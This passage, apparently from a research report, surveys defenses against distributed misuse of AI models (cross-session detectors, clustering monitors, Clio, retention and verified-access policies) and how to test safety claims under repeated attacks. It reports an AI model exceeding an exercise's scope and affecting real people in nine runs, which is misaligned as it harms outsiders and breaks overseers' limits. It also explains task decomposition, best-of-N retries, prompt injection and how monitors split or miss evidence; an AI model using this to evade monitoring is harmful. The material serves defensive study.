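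The test was hard because the harmless users also asked about sensitive biology. Their requests were parts of questions that leading models almost never refuse. But the small classifier had an advantage, because it had trained on requests from the same attack program that it later had to detect. Even with a score of 0.86, an average of 1,400 out of 10,000 harmless users would still rank above a randomly chosen harmful one.

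False positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's history. This may be partly because the buffer keeps only each user's 30 most suspicious requests. The judge reads everything from a user who has sent ten requests but only the 30 most suspicious from one who has sent 400, so a harmless user who sends many requests can look worse than one who sends few.

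### Does it help to read everything?

Current models can read very long texts, so a provider might give the judge a user's whole history. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a judge of this kind, which read every incoming message in order, with two others. One read each session separately, and the other read only the 50 fragments that a ranking program had selected as most informative.

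The first two judges' recall fell by about half between one set of attacks and another in which the harm was visible only across sessions. The second judge had the full log, which fitted easily within its context window, but it still missed the pattern among the ordinary messages. Only the judge with the 50 fragments kept its recall on both sets. Each set had just 54 scenarios and all the judges came from one family of models, so this is early evidence that a good selection can be more useful than a complete record.

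### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman argue that any detector that keeps only what looks suspicious may discard an ordinary answer before a later session supplies the piece that makes it significant. Their detector, Magnet, instead records what each session produced, however innocent it looked.

Experts first list the attacks that concern them and break each one down into the capabilities it requires, meaning usable products such as a document or a working piece of code. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks every capability on the list as present (1) or absent (0). If v₁, v₂, …, vₙ are the rows of marks from a user's n sessions, the user's inventory is

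V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

where ∨ means "or". An entry in V is 1 if at least one session produced that capability, so V is the union of everything the user has obtained. Magnet flags the user when V contains a chosen fraction of the capabilities for any listed attack.

Suppose a family wants to know if someone is planning a surprise party. They watch for a guest list, a cake recipe, an invitation and a playlist, and an alarm sounds once three of the four have appeared.

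| Session | What the answers contained | Inventory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Guest list | Guest list |
| Tuesday | Help with a spreadsheet | Guest list |
| Wednesday | Revised guest list | Guest list |
| Thursday | Cake recipe | Guest list, cake recipe |
| Friday | Invitation | Guest list, cake recipe, invitation (alarm) |

Tuesday's session and Wednesday's repeat add nothing to the inventory, and no later message can remove an item from it. Because Magnet ignores the requests, a false excuse in one of them doesn't directly affect the inventory. This is useful because the operators in Talos's logs usually claimed to have permission for their work.

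Isak and Dressman compared three detectors, all using the same language model, on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another used a compressed history of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, much like Azarafrooz's selected fragments. The F1 score in the table is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
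|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

These percentages are based on 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. Magnet caught 126 of the attacks, the compressed history 121 and the single-session detector 75. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that Magnet is better than a compressed history, but both were clearly better than judging sessions separately. Magnet raised six false alarms and the compressed history seven, only a few more than the single-session detector's three.

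If the inventory never shrinks, mistakes could build up over a harmless user's sessions. Suppose the model wrongly marks each of the four party items in 1% of harmless sessions, independently. The chance that a harmless user has at least three items marked is about 0.3% after ten sessions but 53% after 100. Letting old items expire would reduce these errors, but Magnet would then miss attackers who work slowly.

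Isak and Dressman found that F1 scores changed little when they added harmless sessions to the attack scenarios. This shows that Magnet can still find the evidence in a longer history, but it does not show how often a harmless user with years of sessions would trigger an alarm.

Magnet can also detect only what the experts have listed. Isak and Dressman compare it to security software that recognises known threats by their signatures. Their attacks came from two areas of harm that experts had already broken down, so the results provide little evidence of how well Magnet would detect attacks nobody has anticipated.

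### Connecting accounts while requests arrive

The buffer and Magnet both need a reliable way to tell that two sessions belong to the same user. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown and colleagues, a different team with the same lead author as the buffer study, removed this requirement. Their monitor, from May 2026, looks for related requests among all users. It processes each request in up to four steps:

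1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar texts from any account. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
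4. If the request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicious material, a second judge reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious earlier texts. It then allows or refuses the request.

The cluster triggers the fourth step only if it contains a minimum number of texts above a certain score and its highest scores add up to more than a threshold. Several moderate scores can therefore lead to a review even if none of them would alone.

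Suppose ten students split up a take-home history exam, and each asks a chatbot one question from a different account. Each request looks like ordinary revision and scores 0.4. All ten fall into one cluster because they concern the same chapter. If the threshold is 1 and the rule adds up the three highest scores, the third request brings the total to 1.2, and the second judge reads all three together and may recognise the exam. But requests from another class revising the same chapter would fall into the same cluster, so the judge still has to distinguish cheating from revision.

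The clusters also reduce the amount of computation. If a million earlier transcripts form 5,000 clusters, a new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The earlier image detector cleared its record after each detection because comparisons took too much computation, according to *Blacklight* (2020). In the new monitor, the second judge uses the most computation, but few requests reach it. For about 99% of requests, the response took almost no longer than with the standard monitor alone.

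### How much did the connections add?

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks, based on security exercises, in simulated traffic. Harmless conversations, taken from records of coding agents and web assistants, outnumbered the attackers' conversations by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
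|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Connecting accounts raised recall by about 11 percentage points when the false positive rate was held at 1.47%. It more than halved the share of harmless conversations refused when recall was held at 85%. These results cannot be compared with the standard monitor's recall of about 20% in the team's earlier test, which used different tasks.

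A refusal near the end of a campaign counts as a catch even if the attacker already has most of what they wanted. The team therefore also counted the harmful steps attackers completed before the first refusal, and found that the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier.

The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a provider may need to filter traffic first so that harmless conversations do not overwhelm the harmful ones. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even in this simulation, a false positive rate of 1.47% means that about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations were wrongly refused.

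### Two months of testing by experts

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. They could see how the monitor worked, including its scores and clusters, which real attackers normally could not see. They attempted tasks that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not, so that a success would represent real uplift.

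In the exercise, the monitor sometimes split the evidence of one campaign among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. It also kept ambiguous examples for too long, which caused false alarms. The final version considers several related clusters for each request, removes duplicates and gives the judge only the most suspicious examples.

The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers divided a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 (82%) in which they tried to mislead the second judge. The monitor changed during the exercise, so these figures are not a success rate for the final version. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

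The team designed the monitor for distributed attacks, but it also caught repeated jailbreak attempts. Testers who found a promising approach tended to reuse variations of it in new sessions and under new user names, so the second judge could compare several versions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

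This result suggests that the monitor could help against repeated sampling and iterative refinement as well as decomposition. The series of similar attempts reveals the attacker, as it did in image classification. The bakery script would again produce a large cluster, but its requests should have low suspicion scores and so would not normally reach the second judge.

### Looking for patterns afterwards

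A provider can also examine large numbers of conversations afterward. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to do this. A language model first briefly describes aspects of each conversation, such as the task involved. Clio converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts them into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and summary and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

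Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

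Clio can also find mistakes in other safeguards. It showed that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless conversations about the fighting statistics of creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. Looking at the whole cluster of conversations made it clear that the error was systematic.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, it protects privacy by discarding clusters that come from only a few accounts. It does not apply this rule in safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. People review suspicious clusters before Anthropic acts, and it does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the system as still in use.

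Clio analyses conversations after they happen, so it cannot stop those answers from reaching the user, though it can lead to action that prevents further ones. It also needs many similar conversations to form a pattern, so it could miss a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues report the networks Clio found but not how many it missed, so its recall is unknown.

### What each design has to know and store

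| Defense | What the provider must supply in advance | What it stores | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user buffer | A classifier that can score single requests | Up to 30 requests per user | One score and one reading of the buffer per request |
| Magnet | A list of attacks and the capabilities each requires | One yes-or-no mark per capability for each user | One reading of the answers per session |
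| Online stateful monitor | A scoring model, a misuse policy and tuned thresholds | Cluster centres and suspicious texts from all users | One score and a comparison with every cluster per request, plus a rare second reading |
| Clio | A question to ask about each conversation | Descriptions and clusters from a sample | A separate run over the whole sample |

Magnet's inventory takes up the least space. With 200 capabilities, it needs 200 bits (25 bytes) per user, or 2.5 gigabytes for 100 million users. Storing thirty requests of 1,000 characters each would take about 30 kilobytes per user, or three terabytes in total. A large provider could manage either amount, so the computation needed to read and judge the material is probably a greater constraint than storage. In the team's tests, the online monitor's storage grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

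A bigger difference is what must be known in advance. The buffer and the online monitor both select what their judges read partly by the suspicion scores of single requests. Those scores help little when every part of a task looks ordinary, which may be common, as it was in DecompBench. Magnet does not need a part to look suspicious, but someone must have already put that part on the list. Clio forms its clusters without a definition of misuse, but relies on people to notice which clusters matter.

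An attacker can weaken the buffer and Magnet by spreading a task over several accounts, although according to the buffer study, opening and switching accounts costs money and can itself look unusual. The online monitor and Clio can still connect the accounts if their conversations are similar.

The newspaper's crossword would suit Magnet best. The newspaper has the full solution, so it could treat each answer as an item on the list and block an account that had obtained half of them. The online monitor might find nothing, because three clues could be about a river, an opera and a chess opening, and those requests would probably end up in different clusters.

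## What do these defenses cost, and what else can a provider do?

A monitor on a large service will flag far more harmless accounts than harmful ones, because harmful accounts are so rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and a monitor with 66% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate. The monitor flags 66 of the malicious accounts and about 15,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.4%, and a provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 227 harmless users for each attacker.

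The flag is still informative. A malicious account is 44 times as likely as a harmless account to be flagged (66% divided by 1.5%), so a flag raises the chance that an account is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 228, which justifies reviewing the account but not banning it.

These rates are close to those Brown and colleagues measured for their online monitor, but they counted recall per attack and false positives per conversation. The false positive rate per account could be much higher. If each harmless account has 20 conversations, each with an independent 1.5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor will flag about 26% of harmless accounts.

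### Checking flagged accounts in stages

A provider can use the monitor to decide which accounts deserve a more expensive check. In a continuation of the example, a second automated check flags 90% of the malicious accounts it receives and clears 95% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then flag 90% of the remaining malicious accounts and clear 98% of the remaining harmless ones.

| After this stage | Malicious accounts left | Harmless accounts left | Share that is malicious |
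|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Monitor | 66 | about 15,000 | 0.4% |
| Second automated check | 59 | 750 | 7% |
| Human review | 53 | 15 | 78% |

If a human review takes half an hour, reviewing everything the monitor flagged would take about 7,500 hours. The second check reduces this to about 400. But each stage misses some attackers, so 47 of the original 100 now escape.

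The second check may also clear fewer harmless accounts than the table assumes, because the ones that reach it are those that most resemble misuse. If it cleared only half of them, reviewers would receive about 7,500 harmless accounts.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, can pass a blocked question about security, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Somewhat weaker answers may be tolerable at a 5% rate, even though bans at that rate would not be.

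### What providers keep and who can read it

The later checks need stored conversations. Many businesses have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider keeps neither their requests nor the model's answers after processing them. These contracts rule out the kind of conversation store that the buffer and the online monitor use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately.

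Anthropic responded by restricting the contracts. Since June 9, 2026, it has by default kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as best-of-N, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary monitoring logs for business customers for up to 30 days by default.

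A provider that deleted unflagged requests after 30 days could not connect one from March with a related one from June, which the per-user buffer can do. It could delete the text and keep only a brief judgment of it, like the yes-or-no marks in Magnet's inventory. This would expose less of what people wrote, but an old and possibly mistaken judgment could stay on a user's record for years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company already stores flagged conversations from consumer accounts for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven.

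Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's rule with OpenAI's plan to monitor businesses without retaining their data. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which flags go to the customer's own staff and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

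These systems should work well against a rogue employee or a thief using a company's stolen login. They are less suited to a company that misuses the model itself, because its own staff would investigate the alerts. OpenAI can still act on the limited signal it receives, and it reserves the right to keep and review flagged conversations from specific customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Neither company said in its announcement whether its system can compare conversations from different customers, which it would have to do to detect an attack spread across several customers.

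While Anthropic introduces its system, it is offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models for their internal business applications, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic, but the company has argued that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

### Objections to storing and reporting conversations

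Police and people bringing lawsuits also seek access to stored conversations. The American digital-rights group EFF (2025) argues that chat logs deserve the same protection as letters and emails, so the authorities should need a warrant for a particular person's records. It is especially worried about "reverse" warrants, which require a company to search all its users' data for, say, anyone who typed a certain phrase. A database that already groups similar requests from all users would make such searches easier. EFF also warns that people may stop asking about abortion, protests or abusive relationships if they fear that others will read their questions.

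EFF asks companies to store less, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish the number of demands they receive. The providers' current policies meet part of this request. Short retention limits what the police can obtain, and customer-held keys can prevent the provider from reading the content. But the strongest protections are for businesses, while EFF's examples mostly concern individuals using consumer chatbots. A promise to restrict employee access also does not override a valid court order.

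People also disagree about whether providers should report users to the police. Eight months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the shooter's account but did not alert the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Canadian ministers threatened regulation. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, objects that making companies responsible for reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage more surveillance. In the United States, the civil-liberties lawyer Jennifer Granick expects lawsuits to determine what companies must report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

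In the base-rate example, a provider that reported every account its monitor flagged would report 15,000 harmless users and 66 attackers to the police. If it waited for human review, it would report 15 harmless users and 53 attackers. A company penalized only for failing to report would have a reason to report before review.

### Who is behind an account?

A person whose account is banned can open another. Anthropic's claim that three developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests how many accounts a few developers can obtain. In their study of the per-user buffer, Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to obtain. Banks must already identify their customers, so a provider might eventually be able to identify the person behind an account from its payment method.

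Checking every user would be a heavy burden, so providers have concentrated on those who want help with sensitive work. A request to analyse a piece of malware may come from an attacker or a defender, and the provider often can't tell which from the text. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access to advanced security capabilities should increase with trust and validation. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both companies now run programs with several levels of access. OpenAI calls its program Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar one.

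| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Blue and Red | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| Open to individual applicants | Blue only | Defense only |
| Review | Approval not automatic | Decision or request for more information usually within seven business days; US government involved at the highest level |
| Zero data retention | Needs separate approval | Only for customers with an exemption |
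| Work for outside clients | Not allowed under ordinary access | Needs separate approval |

Anthropic has also given approved biology researchers access to its Mythos 5 model, according to Forrester.

Restricting access makes the base-rate problem easier to manage, even if verification keeps out few attackers. With 10,000 verified accounts and the same 1.5% false positive rate, the monitor would raise about 150 false alarms, few enough for people to review all of them. However, neither company says in its program description how many harmful applicants it rejected or how many approved users later misused their access, so it is hard to judge how well the vetting works.

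The burden on honest researchers is easier to see. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals seeking trusted access from OpenAI must show government identification and, since September 1, 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey. The passkey makes a verified account harder to steal. In Anthropic's identity checks, a company called Persona collects and holds the person's ID and selfie. Anthropic does not accept student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs.

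Independent researchers also get less access, even after passing these checks. On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only users with Red access get reduced refusals, and individuals cannot apply for it. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. One researcher described in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) how Anthropic's system blocked their work in the morning and the company approved their access within three hours. The newsletter suggests that it helps to have public work tied to a specific organisation, but newcomers may not have any.

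EFF opposes a US bill that would require chatbots to check every user's age. It warns that companies holding identity documents have been breached repeatedly, and that such checks could link every conversation to a named person. This objection applies less to security programs, because people can use the ordinary models without joining, but it would apply more if providers moved more everyday work behind the same checks.

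### Limits on requests and feedback

Rate limits restrict the number of requests an account can send in a given time. The evidence for them is mostly indirect and comes from the growth curves for repeated sampling. In the earlier power-law example, reducing the number of attempts per task from 1,000 to 100 lowers the attack success rate from 69% to 47%. This gain is modest, and the limit could stop an honest programmer's agent from working. Rate limits should help even less against decomposition, since the attacks in the buffer study needed at most twelve calls to the strong model per task.

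A limit on blocked requests would be more selective. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the provider suspends an account after ten blocked requests. The attacker then has about a 10% chance of success per account and needs about ten accounts for each success. Needing that many accounts is an obstacle only if they are hard to obtain, so the limit's effectiveness depends on identity checks.

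Most honest users would rarely reach such a limit. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on live traffic, a user would make 20,000 requests on average before ten were blocked. But a security student whose requests trigger the filter 5% of the time would reach the limit after about 200. A provider could exempt such people through verified access, or let old blocks expire.

Theory and results from search puzzles support withholding risk scores and detailed explanations from blocked users, but the effect on attacks against real safeguards is uncertain. Withholding them also keeps honest users from learning what went wrong. Human support can partly solve this problem. OpenAI asks trusted-access users to report mistaken blocks with the error message and request number, so staff can investigate without the filter sending detailed replies to an automated loop. The new business systems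 instead give customers the detailed alerts they need to investigate misuse, though a dishonest customer could learn from them too.

### What no single provider can see

A provider can record only the queries sent to its own models, so an attacker who splits questions between two companies leaves each with a partial record. Companies can share information about known attackers, such as their network addresses, account details and tools. Such reports helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the distillation campaigns, but that does not show how many attacks sharing prevents.

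Sharing can also spread mistakes. If several providers banned an account holder because one of them flagged the account, one false alarm could shut an honest person out of much of the market. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that people have reviewed, along with the supporting evidence.

Even good threat reports would miss a task divided among companies' models if no company had recognised the part it saw as suspicious. To find such tasks, providers would have to compare ordinary conversations from all their users, and the objections to surveillance would then apply on a much larger scale.

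Providers also cannot monitor a downloadable model running on someone else's computer. Brown and colleagues note in the buffer study that people can remove such a model's safety training with modest additional training. In the model pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, the strong model's provider would have seen only the harmless part of the work.

As downloadable models improve, attackers can do more of the work where no provider can see it. When Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with stronger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, so even perfect monitoring of GPT-5 would not have changed that score. Qwen3-235B reached 85% with help from Gemini 2.5, which suggests that a guarded model could still add something, but the test had only fifty questions, so the estimate is rough. A provider's service can also help an attacker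 who already has an equally good model, for example by producing outputs 100 times faster than the attacker's own computer could.

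## How should a safety claim be tested when users can run a loop?

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused 99% of harmful requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting an answer, someone who sends the same request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the model always answers the same 1% of requests and refuses the rest, repeating a refused request achieves nothing. The 99% figure fits both cases, so readers can infer little about loops from it unless the developer also reports the results of repeated attempts.

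The result also depends on what the testers learned from each refusal, since a risk score could help them more than a uniform message. It depends too on which other models they could use, because a model can refuse every forbidden request and still answer the parts of a task that has been divided up. A more complete claim would be that a safeguard failed on 12 of 200 tasks within 1,000 attempts each, that testers saw only a uniform refusal and could use any downloadable model, and that people confirmed every failure the judge reported.

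### A judge that is wrong once in 1,000 times

The last condition matters because a judge's rare mistakes add up. Suppose a recipe chatbot must never include nuts, and it never does. A tester collects 1,000 recipes for each of 50 dishes and checks them with a program that mistakes nutmeg for a nut in 0.1% of the recipes. The program will report about 50 failures among the 50,000 recipes. If these are spread randomly across the dishes, about 32 of the 50 dishes will have at least one, so the tester will measure a 63% failure rate within 1,000 attempts, even though the chatbot never failed. With one recipe per dish, the tester would probably have seen no failures.

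Missed failures matter less as attempts increase, because the judge can catch a failure when it recurs. If 1% of the recipes for a dish contained nuts and the program missed half of those at random, it would still have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one when checking 1,000 recipes.

The simplest remedy is for a person to read the 50 flagged recipes. A second program would help only if it did not make the same mistake about nutmeg. The tester could also measure the judge's error rate on recipes known to be free of nuts, but this takes a large sample. A judge that makes no mistakes on 150 recipes could still have a false positive rate of 2%, which is 20 times the rate in this example.

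### Results by number of attempts

The most detailed public results of this kind are about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. The attacker is usually an outsider rather than the user, but can retry in the same way.

Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports results separately by setting and number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. The 78.6% and 57.1% rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they may come from very few test scenarios.

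The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an earlier model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had the same 4.7% chance of failing each time, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The average success rate rises more slowly than that because some targets are harder to break, as in the growth curves for repeated sampling.

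In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from four companies in mid-2026, only Anthropic's, for Opus 4.8, showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.6, which show low failure rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

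A model's settings can matter as much as the route. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates without safeguards. Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable with extended thinking on (31.5%) than off (17.8%), while Opus 5 was slightly less vulnerable with it on (3.7%) than off (4.3%).

The September cards summarise their results as rankings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A ranking, too, should state the number of attempts allowed, because two models can change places as attempts increase.

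Government institutes also use repeated runs. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise it had run 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of the runs, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. At a 21% rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

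The institute also helped design a public competition with its US counterpart, CAISI, and several developers. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 testers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, an average of about 21,000 per model, and that every model failed at least once. With that many attempts, a model that fails once in 5,000 would almost certainly fail at least once, as would one that fails half the time, so the individual failure rates are much more informative than the fact that all 13 failed.

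A test in which every attack fails also has limits. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below one in 2,000. At exactly that rate, someone who made another 2,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. The programmer Willison (2026) adds that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

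### Searching an agent's possible trajectories

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare behavior. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching for it instead, with a program called BOA. (This is a different study from the one on RECAST.)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tester who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely a whole trajectory is. BOA builds a tree of possible continuations, four tokens at a time. When the agent calls a tool, BOA runs the tool in a test environment and continues from the result. It explores broadly at first, then concentrates on the branches that a judge model considers most dangerous. It drops branches that are much less likely than a typical trajectory of the same length. A fixed cutoff would not work, because any long text has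 a tiny probability. The result is a safety score:

safety score = probability of the safe trajectories above the cutoff / probability of all trajectories above the cutoff

Suppose an office agent is asked to tidy a folder. It archives the duplicates with probability 60%, asks for confirmation with probability 25% and deletes the originals with probability 5%. The remaining 10% is spread over many trajectories below the cutoff. The safety score is the safe share of the probability above the cutoff, which is 85/90, or about 94%. A test that followed only the most likely trajectory would miss the deletion, and five random runs would miss it 77% of the time. But the score leaves out the last 10%, so the true chance of a safe run could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

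A safety score for one task can be used to predict the results of repeated runs of that task. If each run has a 94% chance of being safe, ten independent runs have about a 46% chance of including at least one unsafe run. An average score over many tasks can't be used this way, because tasks differ in difficulty.

Lin and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 72 tasks, chosen so that some looked safe in an ordinary test and others did not. On the tasks where all four models had looked safe, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 on average, so about 12% of the measured probability led to unsafe behavior. They also used the scores to compare two sets of protective instructions on seven prompt-injection tasks, one written for prompt injection and the other a more general safety reminder. The costs in the table are averages over all 72 tasks.

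| Model | Score with no defense | With specific instructions | With general reminder | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 | 92,900 | 358 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 6,700 | 122 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 12,800 | 139 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 | 1,100 | 190 seconds |

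The general reminder seems to have made the smallest model slightly less safe. Seven yes-or-no verdicts could not have shown a change of seven points, because each verdict is worth about 14 points. Searching all 72 tasks on all four models, one at a time, would take a modest amount of compute, about 16 hours on the high-end H100 chips that the team used. The smallest model needed far more tokens because it kept making invalid tool calls and retrying.

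For most of the models, BOA's search generated about as much text as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. Lin and colleagues compared it with only one run per task, so the experiment does not show that BOA finds more unsafe behavior than ordinary sampling would with the same amount of generated text. They define the safety score by probability, but in their experiments they describe it as the fraction of explored trajectories that were safe. If they did not weight that fraction by probability, the score would make every model look less safe than it is, because the search targets unsafe trajectories.

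A larger experiment would still have two other problems. Harmful behavior may be spread over thousands of wordings, each too unlikely to pass the cutoff, even if together they are fairly common. A search guided by a judge will also tend to find the judge's mistakes, such as nutmeg in the recipe example, much as selection with a flawed scorer finds answers that exploit the flaw.

### DecompBench and tasks that can be divided

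BOA examines what a model might do with one request, so it would not detect harm spread across several requests that each look harmless. DecompBench, which Kothamasu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, tests for this. Each of its 253 agent tasks must be harmful as a whole, require several dependent steps, divide into parts that look harmless alone, and be too hard for a weak model that does not refuse requests.

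Because of the third condition, the researchers had safety classifiers read each part in isolation. Human reviewers agreed with 95% to 99% of the classifiers' labels in a sample of 150 parts. Without the classifier check, a high refusal rate might mean only that someone had divided the tasks badly.

Agents also have to refuse the whole tasks, because otherwise dividing the tasks would reveal little about safeguards. Two of the agents refused 88% and 90% of DecompBench's whole tasks. On two earlier benchmarks for agents, Kothamasu and colleagues found refusal rates of only 11% to 29% and 20% to 55%.

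The six agents that usually refused whole tasks refused 6% to 17% of tasks that were divided into parts, counting a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it. With six parts per task, that is equivalent to refusing roughly 1% to 3% of the parts, so a developer has to say whether a refusal rate counts tasks or parts.

The same agents' success rates on divided tasks, 43% to 68%, are for one attempt at each task. The team ran the smaller models three times and got similar averages, but these do not show whether the same tasks succeeded each time. Most failures came from a lack of skill, but a retry might sometimes succeed anyway, so an attacker who runs a loop could do better than the published figures.

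Judge error is a smaller concern here. A language model helped judge about a quarter of the checkpoints, or roughly one per task, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 150. Even if the model was wrong in every disagreement, its errors could not explain a rise from under 3% to more than 40%.

### PASTABench and the right moment to intervene

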